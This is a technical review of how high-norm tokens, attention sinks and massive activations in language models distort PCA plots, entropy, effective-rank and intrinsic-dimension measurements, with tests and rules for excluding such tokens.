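Researchers reported clusters in hidden states well before massive activations became a common topic. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds. They wanted to qualify the finding that nearly all of a model's vectors fall within a narrow cone, and they argue that the vectors are spread more evenly over directions when viewed differently. The abstract does not link the clusters to first tokens, punctuation or early positions, so it does not show whether they are an artefact or a real division between early and later positions.

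In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) grouped hidden states from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and looked at which tokens each cluster contained. Most clusters contained punctuation such as full stops and commas. High-norm delimiters probably don't explain this in GPT-2, because it has massive activations only at its first token.

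Their data also show how much a text's layout matters. They used short sentences such as "A man is crying.", in which the first full stop is the last token. In a model with high-norm delimiters, such sentences would produce one extreme group at the start and another at the end. The same model that appears to separate early from late tokens in long documents could then appear to separate both ends of a sentence from its middle.

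A punctuation cluster can also carry real information, which is lost if all punctuation is removed from the plot. Rajaee and Pilehvar took 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in each group had the same grammatical structure but different meanings. The nearest neighbours of a full stop, a comma, "the" or "of" often came from the same group. This happened less often after they removed each cluster's dominant directions, so those directions encoded something about sentence structure.

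They disagree with Cai and colleagues about GPT-2. Even after they subtracted each cluster's mean separately, GPT-2's vectors lay along a line instead of spreading out evenly. Nearly identical first tokens can't easily explain that line, because k-means would probably put them in their own cluster, and subtracting its mean would move them all to the origin. If first tokens are involved, they must differ noticeably in length at that layer.

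### Tests that tell the two apart

An artefact and a real positional pattern can look the same in one plot, but they respond differently when the researcher changes the text or the fit.

| Test | If extreme vectors cause the group | If position causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour the points by vector length | The group consists of the longest vectors | The group includes vectors of ordinary length |
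| Put new text in front | The old first word joins the content tokens, and most other words hardly move | All the old words move towards the later positions |
| Move the first full stop | The second group moves with it | The early positions stay where they were |
| Refit without high-norm tokens | The gap disappears | Early and late positions remain apart |

Colouring the points by vector length takes the least work. A logarithmic colour scale is best, because lengths can differ by a factor of 100 and a linear scale would give all the content tokens the same shade. In a plot of averages, the length of the average is a poor guide because it mixes a few long vectors with many ordinary ones. It is better to calculate the fraction of texts with a high-norm token at each position. If the averages shift along PC1 in proportion to that fraction, punctuation is probably causing the curve.

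Adding text before a passage changes each word's position without changing the word itself. In Llama and Qwen models, where most tokens develop massive activations only at position 0, a single extra token should usually move the old first word into the content cloud. In GPT-2, a prefix of 50 tokens should also move all the old words 50 steps along the helix. The added text also changes the context, and researchers can estimate that effect by comparing several unrelated prefixes of the same length. For documents cut into pieces, they can instead shift the cuts by 64 tokens and see whether the group's members change.

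In LLaMA2-7B, the effect of the prefix depends on whether it contains a full stop. If it does, that full stop becomes the first one in the text, and the old first full stop should lose its massive activations. If it doesn't, the old full stop should keep its long vector, and the second group should move with it to a later position. In Mistral-7B, even adding a BOS token at the start removes the massive activations from the first full stop.

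Researchers can move a delimiter without adding text by replacing the first full stop with a comma or by selecting texts whose opening sentences differ in length. Suppose the first full stop falls between positions 10 and 30 in one set of texts and between 60 and 80 in another. According to the averaging formula, positions 10 to 30 should be displaced in the first plot and positions 60 to 80 in the second. Real positional structure should be much the same in both plots.

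Refitting without high-norm tokens is the most direct test, but the result is easy to misread because removing any points can rotate the axes. Yedidia got a different picture from the first 100 position vectors alone than from the same vectors within the full set, even though those vectors contain no text. A changed picture therefore does not prove an artefact. A better criterion is whether the components still predict a token's position in texts left out of the fit. For this test, the researcher should choose which tokens to remove by their norm, since removing the first 50 positions would also remove any real structure there.

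The tests can also show that both explanations apply to the same plot. GPT-2 has both a high-norm first token and a real helix, so a refit should close the gap between position 0 and the other positions but keep those other positions in order.

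## When the distortion is in a number: entropy, effective rank and anisotropy

Researchers can also describe each layer with a single number instead of a plot. Entropy, effective rank and anisotropy all measure how evenly a set of hidden states spreads over the available directions. They use every dimension, so they avoid the distortion that projection can cause. But they weight each token by its squared length, as PCA does, so one high-norm token can determine the result. Readers who see only the number can't spot that token as they could a stray point in a plot.

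### Three measures from one list of singular values

Take the matrix X of hidden states for one text at one layer, with one row per token. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the extent of the rows along a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to the total squared length of all the rows, ‖X‖², so direction j has the share

pⱼ = σⱼ²/‖X‖².

Anisotropy is the largest share, p₁. If the researcher has subtracted the mean row first, it equals the PC1 share. Its inverse, 1/p₁, is the stable rank that Song and Zhong reported for Llama 2. Matrix entropy takes all the shares into account:

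H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The entropy H is zero when all the rows lie on one line through the origin, and it reaches log r when the rows spread equally over r directions. Effective rank converts the entropy into a number of directions, e^H with natural logarithms or 2^H with bits. The four points that illustrated PCA have shares of 90 and 10 percent after centring, so their entropy is 0.47 bits and their effective rank is 1.38.

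Papers define effective rank differently. Roy and Vetterli's original version uses shares of the unsquared singular values, which gives weak directions more weight. For the four points it is 1.75. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that this version never exceeds e^H, but the four points are a counterexample. The correct result is that it is never less than e^H.

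Papers also differ on centring. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) argues that isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix alone, so a measure of it should ignore the mean. The mean vector computed in the paper for GPT-2 has coordinates as large as 198, and an uncentred measure counts such a shared offset as anisotropy even if the tokens differ equally in all directions. Centring does not remove the effect of outliers. The proposed score ignores the mean, but a single distant token can still push it towards zero by making the variance along one direction much larger than the rest.

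### How one long vector determines the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one long row sets a lower limit on the largest singular value of an uncentred matrix:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

Here M is the squared length of the first token's hidden state x₀, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other hidden states. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the others line up with x₀. If θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, then

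α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ,

where the sum runs over every token except the first.

The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, so any such v gives a lower bound. In their proof, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues choose the direction of x₀. The first row contributes M, and each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, for a sum of αR over those rows. Dividing M + αR by the total squared length, M + R, shows that the anisotropy is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

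Suppose a text has one vector of length 1,000 and 127 of length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 127 × 100, or 12,700. Even if the other vectors are all orthogonal to the first (α = 0), the top share is 1,000,000/1,012,700, or 98.7 percent. The share stays between 98.7 and 100 percent whatever the directions of the other 127 vectors.

A lower limit on the top share also sets an upper limit on the entropy. The entropy reaches that limit when the remaining share is spread evenly over all the other directions. In this example the limit is 0.18 bits, while the maximum for 128 tokens is 7 bits.

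The example also shows that the entropy then depends little on the content tokens. The table assumes that they are all at right angles to the first token. It gives the effective rank when they are also at right angles to one another, which is the greatest possible variety, and when they are all the same vector.

| Content tokens | First token | Squared singular values | Unsquared singular values |
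|---|---|---|---|
| 127 different directions | kept | 1.14 | 29.9 |
| 127 different directions | left out | 127 | 127 |
| One shared direction | kept | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| One shared direction | left out | 1 | 1 |

When the matrix includes the first token, the usual entropy is nearly the same for 127 different content directions as for a single one. The unsquared version differs much more between the two cases, but still gives only 30 directions when there are 128.

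Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that their theorem assumes a single long row, while real models may have several. The term α largely corrects for this when the long vectors share a direction, as Wang and colleagues found. Suppose a full stop in the example has a vector of length 700 parallel to the first token's. The lower limit on the top share then falls to 67 percent without α, but is 99 percent with it.

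### First-token length and entropy, layer by layer

The theorem holds for any matrix, so whether it matters for language models depends on how long the first token's vector is. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this length in six models: Pythia-410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B. They ran all 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and recorded three quantities at every layer: the length of the BOS token's hidden state, the entropy, and the share of heads with an attention sink.

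Entropy fell at the layers where the BOS token's vector grew. After each curve was standardised, changes in the vector's length from one layer to the next had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, averaged over the models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Their average correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was only 0.58. Code, general web text and harder mathematics problems gave similar curves.

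The −0.9 shows that the first token is long enough for the theorem to apply in these models. A long enough row lowers the entropy of any matrix, so the −0.9 is not separate evidence about the rest of the text. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the theoretical limits nearly coincide with the measured values. Even a weaker version without α is very close, and the only information it uses about the content tokens is their total squared length.

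Gemma-7B shows the same drop in entropy, but its BOS vector is long from the start, and the drop happens because the other tokens' vectors get shorter. The entropy depends on the ratio of M to R, so a change in either one can affect it.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause more directly by removing the first layer's feed-forward output for only the BOS token in LLaMA3-8B. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing about a hundred times longer. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits where it normally falls to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, dropped to zero. In Pythia-410M, similar ablations removed the drop in entropy but not the sinks, which agrees with Li's result for that model.

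The unit is unclear, because the text gives these values in bits but the captions of similar plots call the entropy normalised, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of 1.4, so even the ablated model's hidden states would lie close to a single line. If 0.5 instead means half of the maximum entropy for a 128-token text, the effective rank would be 11. In either case, the ablation shows that the long BOS vector causes the drop.

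### What the compression valley describes

Skean and colleagues call this drop in the middle layers the compression valley. They attribute it to training the model to predict text from left to right, which they say makes it filter out non-local details halfway through the network. They also tested every layer's vectors as text embeddings, which represent a whole text by one vector, on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by 2 to 16 percent on average.

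Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the valley to propose a theory of three processing phases. In roughly the first 20 percent of the layers, attention mixes information broadly across tokens. From there to about 85 percent of the depth, massive activations compress the representation and attention sinks halt the mixing. In the remaining layers, the token vectors become more equal in length and attention shifts to nearby positions to refine the next prediction. They argue that embedding tasks work best with representations from the middle layers because compression discards irrelevant detail, while text generation needs the later refinement.

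The theorem suggests a simpler reading, in which the valley mostly describes one row of the matrix. In both readings, a massive first token lowers the entropy. They differ on whether the content tokens are compressed as well, which the theorem doesn't imply. In the table above, the entropy is nearly the same whether the content tokens span 127 directions or one.

One result from Skean and colleagues fits the simpler reading well. They measured entropy after each part of a layer and found only mild compression in the raw outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Entropy dropped markedly after each output was added to the residual stream, where massive activations persist. If the layers were compressing the content tokens, we might expect clearer compression in the raw outputs.

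Skean and colleagues also measured curvature, the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next, and found that it falls in Pythia's middle layers. The first token affects only one of these angles, or 1 in 126 for a 128-token text, so it can't account for much of the fall. This suggests that the content tokens do change. But a path can become smoother without becoming lower-dimensional, so the result supports a middle phase of some kind, not necessarily compression.

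The attention measurements in the three-phase theory don't depend on one row of hidden states either. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed how widely each token spreads its attention, averaged over all tokens. This mixing score fell from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers, which is good evidence that mixing decreases when the sinks appear, even if the entropy turns out to describe only the first token.

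Deleting the high-norm rows from the recorded matrix and computing the entropy again would help distinguish the two readings. A valley should remain if the model compresses its content tokens, but it should largely disappear if it comes from the first token. Deleting only position 0 may not be enough, because Delisle and Tan still found a dominant PC1 in Pythia-160M without it.

Running the text without a BOS token is a different test because it changes the model's computation. Omitting the token removes the massive activations in some Gemma models, but according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) it also worsens prediction in every Gemma model tested. A change in entropy could therefore come from the missing row or from damage to the other rows.

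Low values can also come from a real collapse of all the tokens, rather than from one token. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) reports stable ranks close to 1 in small models with seven attention layers in a row, shortly before training failed. A real collapse is more likely there because these layers have no feed-forward parts between them, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* identifies the feed-forward part as the main source of massive activations.

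The case is less clear in *ShiftRAG* (2026), which finds low or falling effective rank in the deeper layers of four fully trained models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, and interprets it as rank collapse. The covariance between different tokens also rises with depth in these models. But covariance grows when vectors get longer, even if the angles between them stay the same, so neither measurement rules out an effect of vector length.

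The choice of statistic can also change the curve's shape. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) applied the unsquared effective rank to 21 models and found no profile common to all of them. For example, Pythia's rank rises in the early layers, while GPT-Neo's falls to a minimum at layer 4 and then recovers.

### Whether embedding tasks use the first token

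If compression of the whole matrix helps embedding tasks, the explanation depends on which rows those tasks use. Neither Skean and colleagues nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say how they combined a text's token vectors into one embedding. With either of the two common methods, the first token's vector itself can't plausibly explain the good results.

The first is to use the final token's hidden state as the embedding. This leaves out the first token's row, although the first token may have influenced the final token through attention.

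The other is to average all the rows. A BOS token's vector is the same in every text, so it adds the same vector to every embedding when the texts are of equal length. A linear classifier can absorb that constant in its intercept, so the constant should neither help nor hurt much. When the texts differ in length, the size of the added vector depends on the number of tokens, so the only information it adds is the text's length.

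The constant should hurt performance on tasks that compare embeddings by cosine similarity. In the example with one vector of length 1,000, two unrelated texts whose content vectors are all at right angles would have a similarity of 0.987 after averaging, because their content would account for only about 1 percent of each embedding's squared length. If a researcher averages all the rows, results should therefore be worse in the layers where the first token's vector is longest, unless something in the content tokens outweighs the effect.

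The advantage of the middle layers must therefore come mainly from the content tokens, while the entropy in those layers is mainly a property of the first token. The first token may still contribute indirectly by attracting attention, which may keep content tokens from mixing too much and so make them better embeddings. Repeating the embedding tasks after removing the massive activations would test this. The ablation in LLaMA3-8B does not test it, because it tracked entropy, sinks and vector lengths rather than performance on those tasks.

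Comparisons between types of model give mixed evidence for the compression theory. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers also do best in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and in Mamba, which does not use attention. Both have much flatter entropy curves than Pythia, so a deep valley is not necessary for good middle layers. Image models fit the theory better. The one that predicts image patches in sequence has an entropy valley and its best accuracy in the middle layers, while in four others accuracy keeps rising towards the last layer.

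The agreement in depth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compression phase covers about 65 percent of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that embedding performance peaks inside this phase, between 25 and 75 percent of the depth, but a peak at a random depth would also fall inside it about two times in three.

In the conference talk *Layer by Layer Uncovering Hidden Representations in Language Models*, Skean (2025) advises researchers to find the best layers by measuring prompt entropy. If the first token dominates the entropy, the measurement mostly locates the massive activations. Testing several layers on the task itself, which the talk also recommends, avoids the problem.

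### The closest recomputation so far

No follow-up from 2026 seems to have recomputed the valley without the first token. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) comes closest. It measured effective rank in 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and compared several ways of preparing the matrix. For each of 19,880 prompt-model pairs, it checked whether the lowest effective rank occurred between the first and last layers.

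| Preparation of the matrix | Minimum between first and last layer | Mean rise from minimum to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 99.97% | 23.2 |
| Centred, then each row scaled to length one | 91.3% | 15.9 |
| Uncentred | 85.7% | 7.6 |

The second row is the most relevant, because scaling gives the first token no more weight than any other token. A minimum inside the network remains in most cases, which counts against the idea that the valley comes entirely from one row with a large norm. The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Eliasof sampled only five depths for this comparison. Three of them were in the interior, so a minimum at a random depth would count as interior 60 percent of the time.

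The scaling also comes after the centring, which is too late to remove the first token's influence. In the example with 128 tokens, the first token's long vector moves the mean by 1,000/128, or about 7.8. Subtracting this mean gives every content token the same component of −7.8 along the first token's direction. The content tokens originally had length 10, so after scaling, that direction holds about 38 percent of each one's squared length, even though they shared no direction before. Scaling before centring would largely prevent this, and so would dropping the first token before computing the mean.

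Several of Eliasof's other results are what we would expect if the minimum came from a nearly constant row. Rewording the instructions, reordering the answers or replacing one of them never changed which layer had the lowest rank. In the six combinations of model and benchmark examined, the feed-forward part lowered the effective rank at the minimum while attention raised it. But a general phase of computation could also begin at the same layer for every prompt, so we can't choose between the two explanations based only on the layer staying the same.

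Eliasof also tested whether the prompt fits into fewer directions at the minimum by keeping only the strongest 25 percent of the directions across tokens. Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, so the edit removed something useful. The weak directions might hold information that the entropy treats as negligible, but the test also removed the average vector that all the tokens share, because it projected the original hidden states onto directions computed from centred data. Losing that vector could lower accuracy on its own.

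The layer with the lowest effective rank is a poor guide to where a model answers best. In Qwen2.5-7B, effective rank is lowest about 11 percent of the way through the layers, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions peaks at about 74 percent. The three-phase theory predicts that answers improve in later layers, so this result doesn't refute it.

### Short vectors and overestimated dimensions

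Very short vectors can cause the opposite error by inflating estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which a set of points lies. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reports this error in embedding tables, which hold the embeddings of all the tokens in a model's vocabulary.

The estimators in question use distances to nearest neighbours instead of singular values. One of them, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour, r₂, by its distance to the nearest, r₁. For N points, the estimate is

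N / Σ log(r₂/r₁),

with natural logarithms. In many dimensions, neighbours tend to be at similar distances, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. If every point had neighbours at distances 10 and 11, the estimate would be about 10. With distances of 10 and 10.1, it would be about 100.

A group of short vectors produces such ratios artificially. Two ordinary vectors of length 10 at right angles are 14.1 apart, but a vector close to the origin is only about 10 away from both. The short vectors, which Quemy calls a hub, are therefore the nearest neighbours of thousands of other tokens, all at almost the same distance.

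Earlier work had found that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's embedding table grows with model size. Quemy reproduced this with a related estimator that uses five neighbours, with estimates rising from 27 for the 160-million-parameter model to 122 for the 12-billion-parameter one. After Quemy removed the shortest 10 percent of the vectors, the estimates for all six Pythia models were between about 10 and 17, and they no longer grew with model size.

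The controls are convincing evidence that the short vectors raise the estimate. In eight of eleven models from several families, removing them lowered the estimate by 41 to 90 percent, while removing a random 10 percent raised it by 6 to 10 percent. In Pythia-160M, putting back a random quarter of the removed vectors raised the estimate from 10 to 26, which restored nearly the whole effect.

High-norm tokens would have almost no effect on TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the ratio of each token's distances to its two nearest neighbours. A distant first token is not a close neighbour of any content token, so it affects only its own ratio, which is close to 1. In a single text of 128 tokens, this would raise the estimate by less than 1 percent. The same token can reduce the entropy of that text to almost nothing, because entropy depends on squared vector lengths.

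Scaling every vector to length one also brought the Pythia estimates down to between 10 and 17, but it doesn't work for every model. GLM-4.7 has 485 vectors of nearly zero length that all point in the same direction, so after scaling they become a tight cluster on the unit sphere. Its estimate was 71 originally, 18 without the shortest vectors, and 90 after scaling.

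## Which tokens to leave out, and when

The simplest way to stop high-norm tokens from dominating a plot or a statistic is to delete their rows first. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. High-norm tokens are nearly the same in every text, so they say little about any particular text.
2. They supply most of the variance, so they determine the first axis.
3. The researcher wants to know how the content tokens differ.

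If all three are true, deleting the tokens removes a large distortion and loses almost nothing useful. But any of the three could be false, and a researcher who accepts them all still needs a rule for identifying which tokens to delete.

### How much high-norm tokens say about a text

There is good evidence that the large values carry little information. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, on hidden states averaged over the first 64 tokens of each text. Mean accuracy with the full vector was 79 to 86 percent across eight models. With only the PC1 coordinate it was 38 to 40 percent, close to the roughly 35 percent expected from random guessing.

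The rest of the vector varies more. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that two high-norm tokens become nearly identical after normalisation even when their other coordinates differ substantially. Those coordinates stay in the residual stream and make up most of the vector again once a late layer cancels the massive values. If a text starts with an ordinary word, they must also carry information about that word, because the model predicts the second word from the hidden state of the first. For example, it should predict "upon" after "Once". In a plot of the last layer, position 0 can therefore be as informative as any other position. But if it holds a BOS token, its hidden state is the same for every text, so leaving it out removes no information about the text.

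Even the length of the first token's vector varies somewhat. In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation of −0.62 between the size of a first token's PC1 coordinate and how common that token is, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors in first position.

The text can also affect which tokens have high norms. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 coordinate in the middle layer with either one average for all tokens or the average for the token's position. They then measured the model's loss at predicting text (lower is better).

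| Model | Unedited | One average for all tokens | Average for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the average for each position works about as well as the true value. In Pythia and Qwen it doesn't, probably because their later high-norm tokens occur at different positions in different texts. Deleting those tokens also removes the information about where they were, unless the paper lists their positions.

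### When high-norm tokens do not dominate

Whether the second premise holds depends on the model, the layer and the texts. For example, the PC1 share was much lower at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B and in Pythia-160M on long texts.

A low share does not prove that PC1 describes the content tokens, as the earlier calculation with 22,500-token texts showed. It is safer to fit PCA with and without the high-norm tokens and compute the cosine between the two PC1 directions. If its absolute value is close to 1, there is no need to leave those tokens out for the first axis. The same check works for the second axis.

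Tokens that account for a large share of the variance are a problem only if they have little to do with the question being studied, so a large share alone is not a sufficient reason to leave them out. In a collection of legal and medical texts, for example, the difference between the two subjects might account for most of the variance, and it would be the main finding.

### When the sink is the subject

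Studies of what sinks do need to keep the sink tokens, because those tokens are the data. For example, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that sinks mark groups of tokens. In their account, later tokens attend to a sink, attention adds nearly the same vector to each of them, and deeper layers can use this shared vector as a tag.

In one experiment, researchers ran a prompt through Phi-3 Medium and found two attention sinks in one head of layer 3. They projected that head's outputs onto the leading principal components and converted the coordinates into colours. Tokens that had attended to the same sink had similar colours, and a similar grouping appeared in the inputs to the feed-forward part of layer 17. The tokens in these groups are content tokens, so the groups would remain if the two sinks were left out of the plot. But a reader of that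 plot couldn't tell that the tokens in each group had attended to the same sink.

Grouping tokens by sink is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens between the two sinks can attend only to the first one. The grouping therefore also partly separates earlier text from later text. The most informative tokens would be those that come after the second sink but still attend to the first.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer model can use such a tag to average only the numbers that follow a separator. The separator acts as a sink and tags every number after it, and the second layer then spreads its attention evenly over the tagged numbers. They claim in their abstract that averaging requires this mechanism, but they prove only that it is sufficient.

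Other work also disputes the idea that sinks have no effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens point away from those of meaningful tokens, and argues that sinks suppress weak contributions from the rest of the text. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Two heads had nearly equal sink scores, 0.76 and 0.78, but removing one improved the overall result by 1.4 percent, while removing the other worsened it by 3.9 percent.

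High-norm tokens belong in the data when a paper makes a claim about everything a model computes, such as the entropy of a whole layer or a method's ability to reconstruct every hidden state. A researcher can still leave these tokens out, but the claim then covers only content tokens.

### Dropping position 0

When deletion is justified, the easiest rule is to drop position 0, as Song and Zhong did. Delisle and Tan tested this rule on 128 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens and refitted PCA after the deletion.

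| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping position 0 works when all the high-norm tokens are there and does very little otherwise. The fractions of high-norm tokens given earlier help explain why. GPT-2 has one such token per text, which came to 1.40 percent of all tokens. At the same text length, the 2.87 percent in Pythia-1.4B is about two per text, and the 1.88 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B is about 1.3. Dropping position 0 therefore removes about half of them in Pythia and three quarters in Qwen. If the remaining ones are equally far from the content tokens, the formula predicts a PC1 share of 92 percent for Pythia and 99.5 percent for Qwen,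 close to the measured values.

A few dozen later tokens would be enough to explain the result in Llama without a BOS token. With a BOS token, by the formula, the first token is about 47 typical distances from the content mean. In the run without one, 46 tokens at that distance among the remaining 9,808, or about one for every three passages, would produce a share of 91 percent. Delisle and Tan do not identify any such tokens. In Mistral-7B, the first full stop has massive activations only if no BOS token comes before it, and something similar may happen in Llama.

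High-norm tokens can also occur thousands of positions into a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, fed long mathematical reasoning to models from 11 families. In DeepSeek-14B, the vectors for the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 had ordinary lengths up to layer 22. After that layer, they were nearly as long as the BOS token's vector and pointed in the same direction. These "secondary sinks" lasted 2 to 22 layers. They also appeared in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, but were weak or absent in small base models.

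Because of secondary sinks, a list of tokens to exclude at one layer is unreliable at another. A researcher plotting several layers, one per panel, could leave out every token that has a high norm at any of them. All the panels then show the same tokens, so no point disappears from one panel to the next just because its vector has become long.

### When index 0 is not the first token

In the same test on Gemma-2-2B, deleting the first entry of each text had no effect when the limit was 512 tokens.

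| Gemma-2-2B | All tokens | First array entry deleted | BOS also deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 tokens, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Up to 512 tokens, with BOS | 70.8% | 70.8% | 11.8% |
| Up to 128 tokens, without BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

The likely cause is padding. Software usually processes several texts together in a rectangular array and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Right padding keeps the first real token of every text at index 0, while left padding puts padding tokens there in shorter texts and moves the first real token later in the row. In *Why does this model use left-padding by default?*, the Hugging Face user smbslt3 describes left padding as the default for Gemma-2. Delisle and Tan used right padding to train their sparse autoencoders, but they don't say which side they padded for this test.

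The token counts fit left padding very well. Adding a BOS token raised the number of real tokens by 128 at the 512-token limit but by only 78 at the 128-token limit. Each text gains one token from the BOS unless it already fills the limit, in which case the software cuts off its last token. So 50 of the 128 texts filled the 128-token limit, and none filled the 512-token limit. With left padding, deleting index 0 would remove the BOS token from only those 50 texts at the 128-token limit and from none at the 512-token limit. According to the formula for the PC1 share, losing 50 BOS tokens should lower the share from 76.5 to 66.6 percent, and the measured value is 66.7 percent.

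The drop to 66.7 percent therefore reflects an indexing problem, and Gemma's high-norm tokens may well all be BOS tokens. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the attention mask, an array that marks each entry as real or padding, and treating the first real entry as position 0.

Deleting padding by its token ID instead can delete real tokens too. GPT-2 has only one special token, and software often uses it as both padding and the BOS token. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils* describes a safer rule, which counts a token as padding only if it belongs to the unbroken run of padding tokens at the padded end of the text.

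Padding tokens can become outliers if a model processes them as part of its input. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) looks for sink tokens in language models that take graphs as input. A large share of the sink tokens it detected in one of these models, LLaGA, were padding.

### Adding a BOS token and deleting its row

The two Llama results suggest improving the position rule by putting a BOS token in front of each text and deleting only its row. The plot then keeps every word, and the first word has a more typical vector because it is no longer at position 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the PC1 share after the BOS row was deleted was only 2.9 percent.

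TransformerLens adds a BOS token at position 0 by default, which makes the first token easy to leave out. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), this default applies only to text input. If a researcher passes in token numbers from another program, the library adds nothing, and deleting position 0 may remove a real word. The documentation also advises turning the setting off for a fragment of a longer prompt, because the extra token shifts every later position by one. It describes this shift as the usual source of off-by-one errors.

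Adding a BOS token does not help with every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first token already has massive activations and so do some later tokens, so another token in front would probably not remove them. In Gemma-2-2B, the BOS token creates the outlier, since the PC1 share is just 8.8 percent without it. Omitting the token is still not a good solution, because Gemma models predict worse without it and the plot would show the model in an abnormal state.

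Some researchers delete all special tokens instead of only the BOS token. The published sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few learned directions) in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections leave out start, end and padding tokens. This doesn't guarantee a balanced dataset either. For layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B, Delisle and Tan found that the relative error outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the overall relative error. If the autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, that ratio is approximately 1/(1 − PC1 share), so PC1's share is about 52 percent even without the special tokens.

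### Cutting by vector length

Deleting tokens by vector length works at any position and with any padding, because length is the property that distorts the plot. Delisle and Tan tested three cutoffs on Qwen3-8B-Base, deleting every token whose vector was more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. The distances D in the table come from the formula for the PC1 share and the fraction of tokens deleted.

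| Layer | PC1 share, all tokens | D, in typical distances | Cutoff 5 or 10 | Cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | about 210 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | about 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | about 19 | 7.9% to 8.0% | 74.9% |

At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs delete about 0.8 percent of the tokens and give the same result, because a wide gap separates the high-norm tokens from the rest. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 deletes almost no tokens. The high-norm tokens are still far enough from the rest to account for most of the variance, but their norms are no longer 20 times the median. A fixed multiple of the median can therefore miss the outliers without warning in layers where their norms have started to shrink relative to the median.

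Sorting the activation vectors by length at each layer and looking for a gap is safer than fixing the cutoff in advance at some multiple of the typical length. If there is no gap, any cutoff will be arbitrary and may remove the content tokens with the longest vectors. Those tokens are unlikely to be a random sample of the text, so deleting them could itself create a pattern in the plot.

First tokens are one in every 128, or 0.78 percent, so they were probably most of the tokens deleted in this test. Dropping only position 0 might still have failed at layer 7, because ten other high-norm tokens among 100,000, at a distance of 210, would account for about four fifths of the variance.

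### Why sink detectors can flag the wrong tokens

Rules for identifying attention sinks, which researchers sometimes borrow, can select the wrong tokens to leave out of a plot. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than average and contributes little meaning. Neither property measures vector length, so a rule based on attention can remove tokens that don't distort the plot. It can also miss secondary sinks, which have very long vectors but receive less attention than the BOS token.

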